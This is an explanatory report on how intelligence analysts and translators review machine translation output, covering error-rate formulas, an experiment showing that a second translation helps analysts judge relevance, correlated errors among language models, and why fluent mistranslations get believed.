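# How reliably intelligence analysts, translators and alert reviewers catch machine errors, and what this shows about human oversight of AI

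## How analysts review machine output, and how to measure a reviewer

Intelligence agencies collect far more foreign text and speech than their staff can read or hear, so they have long used software to translate messages, transcribe speech, pick out items of interest and raise alerts. A person then looks over the output and decides whether to use it, correct it or throw it away. This report calls that person a reviewer, whatever their job title.

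In *AI and expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers and commanders rely on an intelligence service to observe what they cannot and to make sense of it. Software adds another step to this process. The policymaker relies on an analyst, who relies on a machine translation, and a mistranslated word can reach the policymaker unless somebody notices it.

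Agencies accept this because of the volume of material. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, estimates that reading everything available would take millions of analysts. The material also comes in many forms, some of it arrives very fast, and there is so much that it is hard to judge whether any one item is true.

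### One message, from intercept to report

In an invented example, an engineer in Iran sends a colleague a text in Persian saying that 40 pumps will arrive on Thursday, and an American agency intercepts the message. This is signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is mainly responsible for it.

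Before anyone reads the message, software selects which intercepts a person should review, in the simplest case by matching phone numbers or keywords against a list. GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes NSA researchers exploring the use of AI to find the relevant documents in a large pile far faster than a person could. Developers usually build such a program by having people sort a sample by hand, training a model on their choices and running the model on the rest. These models behave unpredictably on data unlike anything in the sample. If the program passes over the pump message, the message goes no further and no later reviewer can correct the error.

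Suppose the program selects the engineer's message, which then goes through machine translation (MT). A phone call would first have to be transcribed by a person or a speech recogniser. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) describes CyberTrans, a platform that gives analysts across the US intelligence community access to MT. For many languages it includes Motrans, a system that uses dictionaries and rules and produces clumsy English. Neural systems, which learn from large collections of translated text, produce much smoother English. Suppose a neural system translates the engineer's message into perfect English but makes one mistake, giving 400 pumps instead of 40.

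Scanning means sorting documents into those worth further analysis and those with "nothing to report" (NTR). Martindale (2022) describes the process in *A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning*, drawing on 20 years' experience of machine translation (MT) in the US government. There is too much text for people who know the language to scan it all, so analysts who know the subject but cannot read the original do the scanning. They read the English translation, mark relevant documents and pass them to a language analyst, often with a short note on what each one seems to be. Martindale's example is a note that a document looks like a progress report on a project called HIGH NOON.

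MT errors can lead a scanning analyst to discard a relevant document because the translation dropped or garbled the crucial words (a false negative), or to forward an irrelevant one because the translation contains a keyword the writer never used (a false positive). Martindale illustrates this with three renderings of one line about lunch. In the first, the writer wants to eat at noon. In the second, the writer wants lunch but has to brief a general on HIGH NOON. The third is dictionary English, in which "general", "high/very" and "noon" appear with no clear connection. An analyst on the HIGH NOON case would discard the first, forward the second and might well make nothing of the third. Without the original, the analyst can only use context and plausibility to decide which version to believe.

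A false positive wastes a translator's time, but a false negative may lose the information for good, because nobody at the next step sees the NTR documents.

The language analyst reads the Persian and writes an official translation, correcting 400 back to 40. According to an NSA recruitment notice, applicants for Chinese language analyst posts must reach level 2 in reading and listening on the government's language scale, which means an adequate grasp of straightforward material on everyday topics. Experienced staff may go on to check their colleagues' work, which the notice calls "language quality control", and to write and release reports. *Operational Language Analyst Somali Level 3*, a private notice on ClearanceJobs, requires level 3 for a post that combines scanning with quality control of complex translations and transcripts.

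The Intercept's *NSA Linguists ‘Panning for Gold’* (2018) reproduces a 2003 article from the NSA's internal newsletter that describes how translations are checked. A senior linguist who knows the target's language, slang and culture checks the text, then passes it to the reporters, the staff who write the intelligence report. Senior reporters and the linguists who handled the original then check the draft report. The article, written by a Spanish linguist, gives examples of errors that show why these checks are needed. One translation warned of a bomb about to explode, but the Spanish word *bomba* can also mean "pump", and here it meant a water pump. In other cases, a "newly discovered" militia had disbanded decades earlier, and a supposed place name that appeared on no map was a swear word.

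The scanners in the 2003 article were themselves linguists, who went through dozens to hundreds of items a day, most of them worthless. In the arrangement Martindale describes, the first person to judge a message cannot read its language. People who can read it work at the later steps and see only the messages the scanner has passed on.

### Why analysts may not report straight from machine translation

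Analysts may use MT to scan messages, but they may not write a report from it until someone who knows the language has verified the text. The example of the 400 pumps illustrates the reason. An analyst who is scanning makes something close to a yes-or-no decision about whether a message is worth a translator's time, and the answer is yes whether it mentions 40 pumps or 400. A report gives particulars, so its readers will plan around a delivery ten times too large. Martindale's own example is an error in numbers or units, which has no effect on scanning but a large effect on a report's accuracy.

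Breaking the rule is tempting because an agency that reported straight from MT could process much more foreign material, and neural output, as Martindale remarks, often looks good enough to use. Martindale and Carpuat nonetheless favoured keeping the rule, after an experiment in which extra translations helped working analysts sort comments but did not reliably help them judge the opinions expressed.

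The rule takes up translators' time, which agencies use MT to save. It keeps unverified machine translation out of reports, but it doesn't help catch relevant documents that a scanner has marked NTR.

### The agencies' plans in 2026

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no person took part in writing it, and Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against the agency's standards for analysis and flag trends for people to investigate. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).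 Within a decade, officers are to manage teams of AI agents, and the agency is to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including some on translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to adopting AI, because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

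The NSA, too, is drawn to AI by the volume of data it handles. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. A month earlier the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in a speech covered by ExecutiveGov that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check". He said the purpose of the checking was compliance with the law. A reviewer could check for legal compliance flawlessly and still miss a mistranslation.

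These plans turn more staff into reviewers. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that officers will move from collecting and processing data to overseeing AI systems and verifying their outputs. Some analysts who already work with AI told Dstl that it felt like baby-sitting "a narrow-minded genius". But it is hard to assess a promise of human review without some way of measuring how well the reviewers do.

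### Scoring a reviewer

Measuring a reviewer takes three quantities in the simplest case, where the reviewer either accepts or rejects each output. The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and rejects (or repairs, where the job allows it). The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

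The user of the material cares about something else, the residual error rate: the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong. It follows from the other three. A wrong output gets through if the machine errs and the reviewer misses the error, which happens to a share *e*(1 − *c*) of everything the machine produces. A sound output gets through if the machine is right and the reviewer leaves it alone, a share (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). The accepted pile is the sum of the two, so

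residual error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

In an invented example, a machine produces 1,000 translations and gets *e* = 10% of them wrong. A reviewer catches *c* = 60% of the wrong translations and mistakenly rejects *r* = 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore catches 60 of the 100 wrong translations and misses 40, and keeps 855 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 895 accepted translations, 40 are wrong. Review has cut the error rate from 10% to about 4.5%, but it has also discarded 45 sound translations.

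A catch rate alone isn't enough to judge a reviewer. Someone who rejects outputs by tossing a coin has a catch rate of 50%, but *r* is also 50%, so the error rate among the accepted outputs is the same as it was before review. Review lowers that error rate only when *c* is greater than *r*.

The formula also gives some idea of how much Kosiba's double- and triple-checking might help against errors of this sort. Suppose three reviewers with the same invented rates check each translation, and any one of them can reject it. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss an error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, and the residual error rate falls to about 0.8%. Together they also reject 14% of the sound translations. If all three judge by how smooth the English is and reach the same verdicts, the second and third add nothing and the rate stays at 4.5%. Real teams presumably fall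 somewhere in between. A language analyst who goes back to the Persian is a far more independent check than a second person reading the same translation.

Many reviewers repair errors instead of rejecting the output. The standard case is post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine translation while consulting the original. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are wrong and the editor catches 60 of them. No translations are discarded, so if every repair succeeded, 40 of the 1,000 would still be wrong, or 4%. But repairs can fail, and editors can introduce errors into good translations. If one repair in ten is wrong and the editor damages one good translation in a hundred, the total rises to 55.

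The error rate is calculated differently when a reviewer chooses among outputs, because the reviewer can be right only if one of the outputs is. If an analyst sees two translations from systems that each err 10% of the time, independently, both are wrong in 1% of cases and exactly one is wrong in another 18%. An analyst who picks the right one 80% of the time when only one is wrong has an overall error rate of 4.6%, while one who picks at random has an error rate of 10%. If the two systems fail on the same sentences, the second translation doesn't help. Martindale, who proposed giving analysts two outputs, worried about which one they would pick when the outputs disagree.

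Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, either by acting on its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Acting on wrong advice lowers *c*, but the formula excludes items the machine never flagged because it counts only what the machine showed the reviewer.

Measuring *c* and *r* is laborious because somebody has to establish independently which outputs were wrong, as Martindale and Carpuat did by having two Persian language analysts work from the original text. An agency's daily records cannot supply this. They may show what reviewers rejected, but an accepted error looks like any other accepted item until something exposes it. Dstl's staff tried structured experiments on AI in intelligence analysis and found them less useful than they had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part in controlled tests, so samples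 may be too small for statistical significance, and people who act on a judgment rarely find out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

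## Sorting foreign text through machine translation

An agency that has analysts scan foreign text in machine translation assumes that they can judge a text even if they cannot read the original. Martindale and Carpuat set out to test this assumption on working analysts, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. The closest was *Putting the "human" back in HLT* (Michael, Bradley and colleagues, 2016), which reported a set of comprehension tests on crowd workers.

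### What crowd workers understood in 2016

The team, from the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University, took 16 passages in each of five languages and obtained four English versions of each. A human translator wrote one. The others came from a rule-based system, a statistical system (which learns phrase translations from large collections of translated text) and a hybrid of the two. For each language, 77 or 78 people read the passages on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. They knew machines had produced some of the translations but not which ones, and almost none of them knew the original language.

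The readers answered multiple-choice questions. Some were about a passage's topic or best title, which is close to what a scanning analyst has to decide. Others were about a particular fact or what a speaker implied, which is closer to what an intelligence report needs. The table gives the average share of correct answers next to the score expected from guessing.

| Passages | Guessing | Human | Rule-based | Statistical | Hybrid |
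|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic news | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Persian news | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Portuguese news | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese conversation | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Russian news | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Russian conversation | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Swahili news | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
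| Swahili conversation | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The Arabic scores of 0.60 to 0.70 for MT do not account for guessing. If readers guessed whenever they did not know an answer, they knew about 81% of the answers from the human translation and between 47% and 60% from the machine translations. For machine-translated Swahili conversation, the same correction gives less than 25%. The statistical system was trained on only 200,000 translated Swahili sentences, compared with 57 million for Arabic.

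One of the Arabic passages was about Michelle Obama's campaign against childhood obesity. The human translator wrote "young people", but the rule-based system produced "guys/al-Shabab", because the Arabic for "the youth" is also the name of a Somali militant group. None of the crowd workers was looking for militants, but an analyst who was looking for them might well have sent the passage on for translation, which would have been a false positive.

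These tests probably overstated how well the software translates. Much of the material was originally English news, so the software was turning translated English back into English, which is likely to be easier than translating the slang friends use with each other. On the other hand, the readers had none of the subject knowledge an analyst would have.

Michael and colleagues also gave six technical abstracts in Chinese to 51 people, most of them advanced students of the language. They translated faster, more accurately and more fluently with MT than with only online dictionaries. When they answered questions about the abstracts, MT made them faster but no more accurate. One student, asked how the question task had differed from translating, answered, "I just trusted the provided MT output."

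### The experiment on 26 analysts

Martindale and Carpuat recruited 26 analysts from a US intelligence agency. All had at least three months' experience of sorting foreign material through machine translation, and none knew the language of the texts. The researchers could not use real intercepts for security reasons, so they used 61 reader comments from Persian-language news sites. Half of the tasks dealt with the war in Ukraine and half with Hezbollah and ISIS. Comment threads are hard for both machines and people to understand, because the writing is informal and each comment depends on the ones before it. The researchers chose them partly for this reason, and regard the results as a lower bound on how well analysts judge relevance.

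The analyst marked each comment as relevant or NTR. For relevant comments, they filled in a short note on which side the comment was about (Russia or Ukraine, Hezbollah or ISIS) and whether the writer was for or against it. They could say they were unsure, and they also rated their confidence. This gives scores for relevance, entities and sentiment, each of which requires more of the reader than the one before.

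Twelve analysts saw one neural translation, from NLLB-200, a free system that covers 200 languages. Fourteen saw that translation next to one from SYSTRAN, a commercial system already familiar to US government users. All 26 analysts also saw output from Motrans, a rule-based system, on two of the four tasks, in an order that varied by analyst. Each analyst judged all 61 comments, for a total of 1,586 judgments.

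Martindale and Carpuat expected a second translation to help. If two fluent translations differ in meaning, at least one of them must be wrong, so the reader knows where to be careful. Agreement between them gives the reader some reason to believe an awkward sentence. Motrans cannot invent content, because every word of its output comes from a word in the source, and it displays alternatives for ambiguous words, such as "who/when" for one Persian word. The researchers hoped it would act as a tie-breaker between the two neural systems.

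Showing people two machine translations of the same text had already had some success outside intelligence work. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Improving machine translation by showing two outputs*, and Gao and colleagues (2015) tested the idea on people communicating with each other through MT. According to Martindale and Carpuat's summary, the second translation improved both performance and confidence without adding to mental effort. Unlike an analyst reading an intercept, though, people in a conversation can ask each other what they meant. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review of the field, readers sometimes choose to consult several MT tools to work out where each has gone wrong.

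The two Persian language analysts who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on relevance across the 556 comments from which the researchers drew the 61 was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on sentiment, for comments both thought relevant, was 0.80. Relevance is therefore partly a matter of opinion even for people who can read the original comment, and nobody working from a translation could be expected to match the answer key every time.

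The same two people graded the translations and judged 49% of NLLB's, 41% of SYSTRAN's and 49% of Motrans's to be potentially misleading, meaning that important information was missing or wrong. They rated few of Motrans's translations good or excellent, but it had the smallest share of complete failures, at 11%, compared with 17% for NLLB and 13% for SYSTRAN.

### How often the analysts were right

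With one neural translation, analysts were right about entities nearly 80% of the time and about sentiment 70.5% of the time, with relevance in between. The entity score was probably highest because a reader can often spot the name "Hezbollah" in an otherwise baffling sentence.

Analysts judged sentiment correctly on 67.7% of the comments that NLLB had translated badly and 72.5% of those it had translated acceptably, a smaller difference than one might expect. These averages imply that roughly four in ten comments had a bad translation, and that more than half of the mistakes about sentiment involved acceptable translations. A better translation system would therefore have removed only some of the errors. The rest presumably came from short comments, missing context and unfamiliar subjects, all of which analysts mentioned afterwards.

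Martindale and Carpuat scored whether analysts judged each comment correctly. An analyst can do that without noticing that the translation is wrong, so these scores also don't measure how often analysts catch translation errors.

The researchers estimated the effect of the extra translations with a statistical model that accounts for differences in analysts' skill and comments' difficulty. The results are odds ratios, the factors by which the odds are multiplied. Odds of 3:1 mean three right judgments for every wrong one, or 75% right. A second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct relevance judgment by 2.26, and Motrans multiplied them by 1.52. Adding both produced a much smaller gain than the two effects combined.

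Martindale and Carpuat illustrate this with a hypothetical analyst who is right 75% of the time with one translation. The last column of the table applies the same ratios to their fitted model's baseline odds of 4.47:1, or 82%.

| What the analyst sees | Odds, starting from 3:1 | Relevance judgments right | Right, from the fitted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural translation | 3:1 | 75% | 82% |
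| One neural and Motrans | 4.5:1 | 82% | 87% |
| Two neural | 6.8:1 | 87% | 91% |
| Two neural and Motrans | 5.3:1 | 84% | 89% |

The fitted baseline is higher than the raw average because it describes a typical analyst on a typical comment, while the hardest comments lower the average. By either measure, a second neural translation removed about half of the wrong relevance judgments. The estimate is imprecise. For an analyst who starts at 75% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the second translation runs from 80% to 92%.

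Analysts did better with all three translations on screen than with one, but apparently worse than with two neural translations alone. This result fits poorly with the tie-breaker idea. Perhaps the dictionary English hindered them, or perhaps a third translation added little. Martindale and Carpuat did not directly test whether three translations are worse than two, so we should not conclude that Motrans did any harm.

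Motrans helped analysts name entities. An analyst with a 75% chance of naming the entity at least partly correctly would have an 84% chance with Motrans. Six analysts mentioned using it to spot keywords, and one described taking single words from it and putting them into the neural translation. A second neural translation might have helped nearly as much, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell, since the same analyst's chance could end up anywhere from 68% to 92%.

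Neither kind of extra translation made a statistically significant difference to judgements of sentiment. Both estimates suggested an improvement (odds ratios of 1.58 for a second neural translation and 1.29 for Motrans), and an experiment with 26 people could easily miss a modest one. The result is still a poor basis for letting analysts report opinions from MT, because baseline judgements were wrong three times in ten and nobody has shown that a second translation reduces that error rate.

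The three models test nine effects in total, and a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. A crude safeguard is to multiply each p-value (the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance alone) by nine. After this correction, the gain in relevance from a second neural translation is still significant, at about 0.013, and so is the gain in entities from Motrans, at about 0.029. The gain in relevance from Motrans and the shortfall when analysts had everything at once are no longer significant.

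### More confidence, and whether it was justified

The analysts who saw two neural translations were also more confident. Among judgments of equal accuracy, the second translation nearly tripled the odds of a higher confidence rating, though the interval is very wide (1.1 to 7.5). Motrans had no such effect.

More confidence is welcome only if it is justified. Martindale and Carpuat call these analysts' confidence "well-calibrated" because the judgments the analysts felt surer of were much more likely to be right. The odds ratios for confidence were 3.2 for relevance, 3.3 for entities and 3.7 for sentiment.

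Their evidence supports the weaker claim that the analysts showed discrimination, the ability to tell their better judgments from their worse ones. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a person who claims to be 90% sure is right nine times in ten. A hypothetical analyst who claimed to be 99% sure of some judgments and was right about 85% of them, and claimed to be 90% sure of the others and was right about 60% of them, would discriminate well but be badly overconfident throughout. The analysts in the experiment rated their confidence on a scale and did not give probabilities, so nobody can compare their confidence with their success rate.

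If analysts' confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect judgments, an agency can send the judgments they feel least sure about to a linguist first. To decide how many of the confident judgments it can leave unchecked, the agency needs that confidence to be well calibrated.

The relevance results are somewhat reassuring. At the same confidence rating, analysts with two neural translations had 1.78 times the odds of being right compared with those who had one, so the second translation does not seem to have worsened any overconfidence. The sentiment results are more worrying, because confidence was the only clear predictor of accuracy, and the second translation raised confidence without demonstrably improving accuracy.

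The analysts liked the extra translations. Fewer than half felt confident that they could get the right information from any single system, including the ones they used at work, against 65% with both neural translations and 73% with a neural translation and Motrans. For relevance, the order was reversed, with the two neural translations ahead of the pair that included Motrans. The gap between 65% and 73% is about two people, so it means little by itself, but an analyst's liking for a display is still weak evidence that it works.

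### How much of the gain to expect in practice

Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing two translations side by side wherever analysts use MT to scan foreign text. This is easy to do and plausibly helps, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller gain on real traffic than in the experiment.

The most important caveat is how the researchers chose the comments. For the Ukraine tasks, they kept only threads in which the two neural translations of at least one comment appeared to express different sentiments. They built four tasks from these and the terrorism threads. Each task had at least two comments on which NLLB was misleading and SYSTRAN was good enough, and at least two on which NLLB was misleading and Motrans was good enough. The researchers set no quota for comments on which NLLB was right and the other system wrong. An experiment on 26 people needs cases in which a second translation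 helps the reader if it is to detect any effect, but ordinary traffic may contain fewer of them.

SYSTRAN was also the better system on this material, and no group of analysts saw its output alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing a better translation rather than from comparing the two. If so, an agency using the weaker system could get part of the benefit by switching systems.

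The test material also contained a higher share of relevant items than real traffic, most of which is worthless. Of the 61 comments, 32 were relevant, and the share ranged from 27% in one task to 81% in another. When relevant items are rare, people search differently and an accuracy figure means something different. Martindale and Carpuat's accuracy score also gives equal weight to discarding a relevant comment and forwarding an irrelevant one, although the first does an agency far more harm. A display could therefore be useful if it made analysts more willing to forward comments, even with no change in accuracy, or do harm by making them quicker to discard comments, even if their accuracy rose.

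The analysts thought the tasks were fairly realistic. In the survey afterwards, 42% said the tasks were about as difficult as their usual work, 42% said they were harder and 15% said they were easier. Two analysts said that they normally sort whole documents. Comparing two translations of a ten-page letter takes much longer than comparing two translations of a one-line comment. Martindale and Carpuat concede that the effort might outweigh the benefit if the software only shows long translations side by side.

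The systems are also dated, since the researchers had their translations made and graded before large language models were available. An agency setting up such a display today would probably use at least one of these models. The researchers suggest that a single language model could supply several translations of the same text. Whether that would help depends on how many mistakes the translations share.

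### Two translations help only if they fail on different texts

In the earlier example, two translation systems each erred on 10% of messages, and both were wrong on only 1% because their errors were independent. Real systems' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the systems learn from overlapping collections of text and tend to mistranslate the same slang.

The usual measure of this is the correlation between errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. If each system is wrong with probability *p*, then

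probability that both are wrong = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability if the errors were independent. The second is the excess due to shared difficulties, which equals *ρp*(1 − *p*) because correlation is defined as that excess divided by *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent errors.

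The next table shows the results for a reader who picks the right translation 80% of the time when only one is right.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Reader ends up with a wrong translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 4.6% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, half the benefit is lost. The reader cannot recover it by being more careful, since even a reader who always picked correctly would be wrong 5.5% of the time.

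Correlated errors also make agreement between the translations less reassuring. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of mistranslating a message, and whenever both are wrong they make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, a message on which they agree has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 6%, and the reader cannot tell which situation applies.

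When two systems disagree, a scanning analyst does not have to decide which is right and can send the message to a linguist instead. The table leaves out this advantage. The second system would contradict the first on 90% of the messages the first got wrong if their errors were independent, and on 45% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Martindale and Carpuat tried to limit the correlation between the two systems' errors by choosing neural systems with different training data, since a system that covers 200 languages will have been trained on English text that a Persian-English system has not. They do not report how often both systems produced misleading translations of the same comment. NLLB's translations were misleading for 49% of the 556 graded comments and SYSTRAN's for 41%. If the errors were independent, both translations would be misleading for about 20% of comments. If the errors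 had a correlation of 0.5, both would be misleading for about 32%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, although on tasks other than translation. It compared 71 models on some 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

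Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked models to say which of two answers was better and checked the verdicts against trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test set. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

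The three researchers convert such figures into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ it is

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Three judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much as 1.3. Hossain and colleagues warn against using the formula behind these figures to predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In this case the vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the individual models.

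Their results are relevant to the suggestion of taking several translations from one language model. They trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random starting point. The two had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 to the effective number. Errors in two translations from a single model may well be even more correlated, because the training is also the same. Nobody seems to have measured this for Persian comments, and it would be worth doing before an agency relied on the method.

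Adding a weaker system can make a group's errors more independent than adding another strong one would. The errors of the leading models and of small open models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. The best three models voting alone were still more accurate. Motrans may have helped with entities for a similar reason. Its English is poor, but a name in its dictionary appears in its output regardless of how the neural system translates the sentence.

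### Who picks the right one

Having a correct answer on the screen doesn't help a reader who cannot recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A Colombian lawyer looking at the 15 answers could correct many of the vote's errors, but someone who knew no law would be inclined to side with the majority.

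An analyst who knows no Persian is in roughly the second position, though subject knowledge partly compensates. Analysts were right more often with two translations, but the results don't show how they chose between them, so Martindale's question of which translation such a reader would believe is still open.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice teaches people where a system tends to fail. They gave 45 crowd workers a task that resembles scanning. Participants heard passages of spoken French, read a machine translation and decided which sentences to send to a "professional" for retranslation. A question-answering program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Participants earned up to 12 points if it answered correctly, minus a deduction for each sentence they had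 sent, and lost six points if it answered wrongly because of a sentence they had not sent.

Over 16 passages, people with fluent or intermediate French got better at picking out the sentences that mattered. The 13 with only basic French fell further behind the best possible score, because they sent more and more sentences to be safe. The groups were small and the participants were not analysts. But they knew some French and could learn from their scores, whereas an analyst scanning Persian messages doesn't know the language and seldom learns what became of a discarded message.

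Han and colleagues found that participants responded most to visible defects, such as an unfinished sentence, and had the most trouble with errors that came from the subject matter. Knowing that machines make mistakes may not help much. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) attributes over-reliance among people who cannot read the original to their inability to check the translation, rather than to great faith in it. They judge it by whether the English reads well and seems plausible, and a fluent mistranslation can do both.

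## Why fluent mistranslations are believed

A reader who knows English but not the original language can judge an English translation's fluency, which is how natural it sounds, but not its adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps.

*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) gives an example in which raters judging by the English alone found a wrong translation more believable than a right one. A film-maker was describing a fire that destroyed film negatives. The negative of one film, "Sputnik", survived because it was downtown at the time. Working from a foreign-language version of the talk, a neural system produced "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", which is clumsy but correctly gives the film's name, where it was and what happened to it. Another translation of the same line read "'putnik' was an interactive film". This is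 good English apart from a missing letter, but it leaves out the negative's survival and adds that the film was interactive, which the speaker never claimed.

Believability is how likely a translation seems to have the right meaning to a reader who cannot read the original. The reader can judge this from the translation's fluency, its plausibility (whether anyone would really say such a thing), and its context, which includes the surrounding sentences and what the reader already knows about the subject. One system produced "the only natural thing is that my son is the vending machine", which is grammatical but hard to believe. "This is my lady" was also a mistranslation, but nothing about it gave raters a reason to doubt it.

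An analyst on a case has more context than a casual reader, but expectations can also make an error more believable. Expectations may have misled the Israeli police who arrested a man in 2017 after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

### How well believability tracks adequacy

Martindale and colleagues had 63 professional translators rate neural translations of 28 TED talks from Arabic, Persian and Korean. The translators scored each passage for fluency and believability seeing only the English, then scored its adequacy against the original.

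Fluency and believability were very strongly correlated (0.94). The correlation with adequacy was 0.69 for fluency and 0.73 for believability, so considering plausibility and context helped raters judge adequacy only a little better than the quality of the English alone. It helped most in Arabic, where the correlations were 0.62 and 0.71.

The researchers also classed each passage as adequate or inadequate, and as believable or unbelievable, according to whether it scored above or below each translator's own average. Raters found 22% of the inadequate passages believable. The other published percentages imply that they found about 83% of the adequate ones believable. A reviewer who rejected every unbelievable passage would catch 78% of the inadequate ones and wrongly reject about 17% of the adequate ones. Since 48% of these passages counted as inadequate, about 20% of those the reviewer accepted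 would still be inadequate.

That is a useful amount of checking for someone who cannot read the original, but the figures are probably too favourable. The raters knew the source languages, and an Arabic translator can often guess the Arabic phrase behind odd English. The same people also scored all three qualities, so they may have scored smooth sentences too highly for adequacy. "Inadequate" here means only "below average", which covers small faults as well as complete failures.

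Readers can also reject adequate translations, as raters did with "I am the emperor of orange", which they found fluent but did not believe. Messages between people who use code names or private jokes will have many accurate translations that sound implausible, and a scanning analyst who trusts only plausible English may discard them.

### What an error does to a reader's trust

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) tested whether readers notice bad translations and become more careful, which would give them some protection against the next one. In an online survey, 89 American adults read five news translations, presented as the work of a single system. The first three and the last were good. The fourth was clumsy for 32 people, misleading for 28 and good for the other 29, the control group. Participants rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then read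 a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again.

After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered as soon as participants saw the next good translation. The misleading translation had no significant effect on trust in the system compared with the control group. Even when participants could see the human version, their trust in the misleading translation barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.11.

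This pilot used only one misleading passage. Participants had nothing at stake, and a modest fall in trust could easily go undetected in a group of 28. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether people noticed that the human translation contradicted the machine's, so some may never have realised they had read a mistranslation.

The participants who lost trust in the clumsy translation had good reason to. Everyone had to choose between two summaries with opposite meanings, and half of those who read the clumsy version chose the wrong one, so they did no better than guessing. The translation kept more of the original meaning than its readers could get from it. Clumsy English is therefore a problem even when a translation is correct, because readers may misunderstand it or give up on it.

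*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports a larger experiment in which people acted on translations and then learned whether they had acted correctly. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four short messages in Spanish with English translations. For each, they said whether the translation seemed correct and chose which of two photographs showed the place she described.

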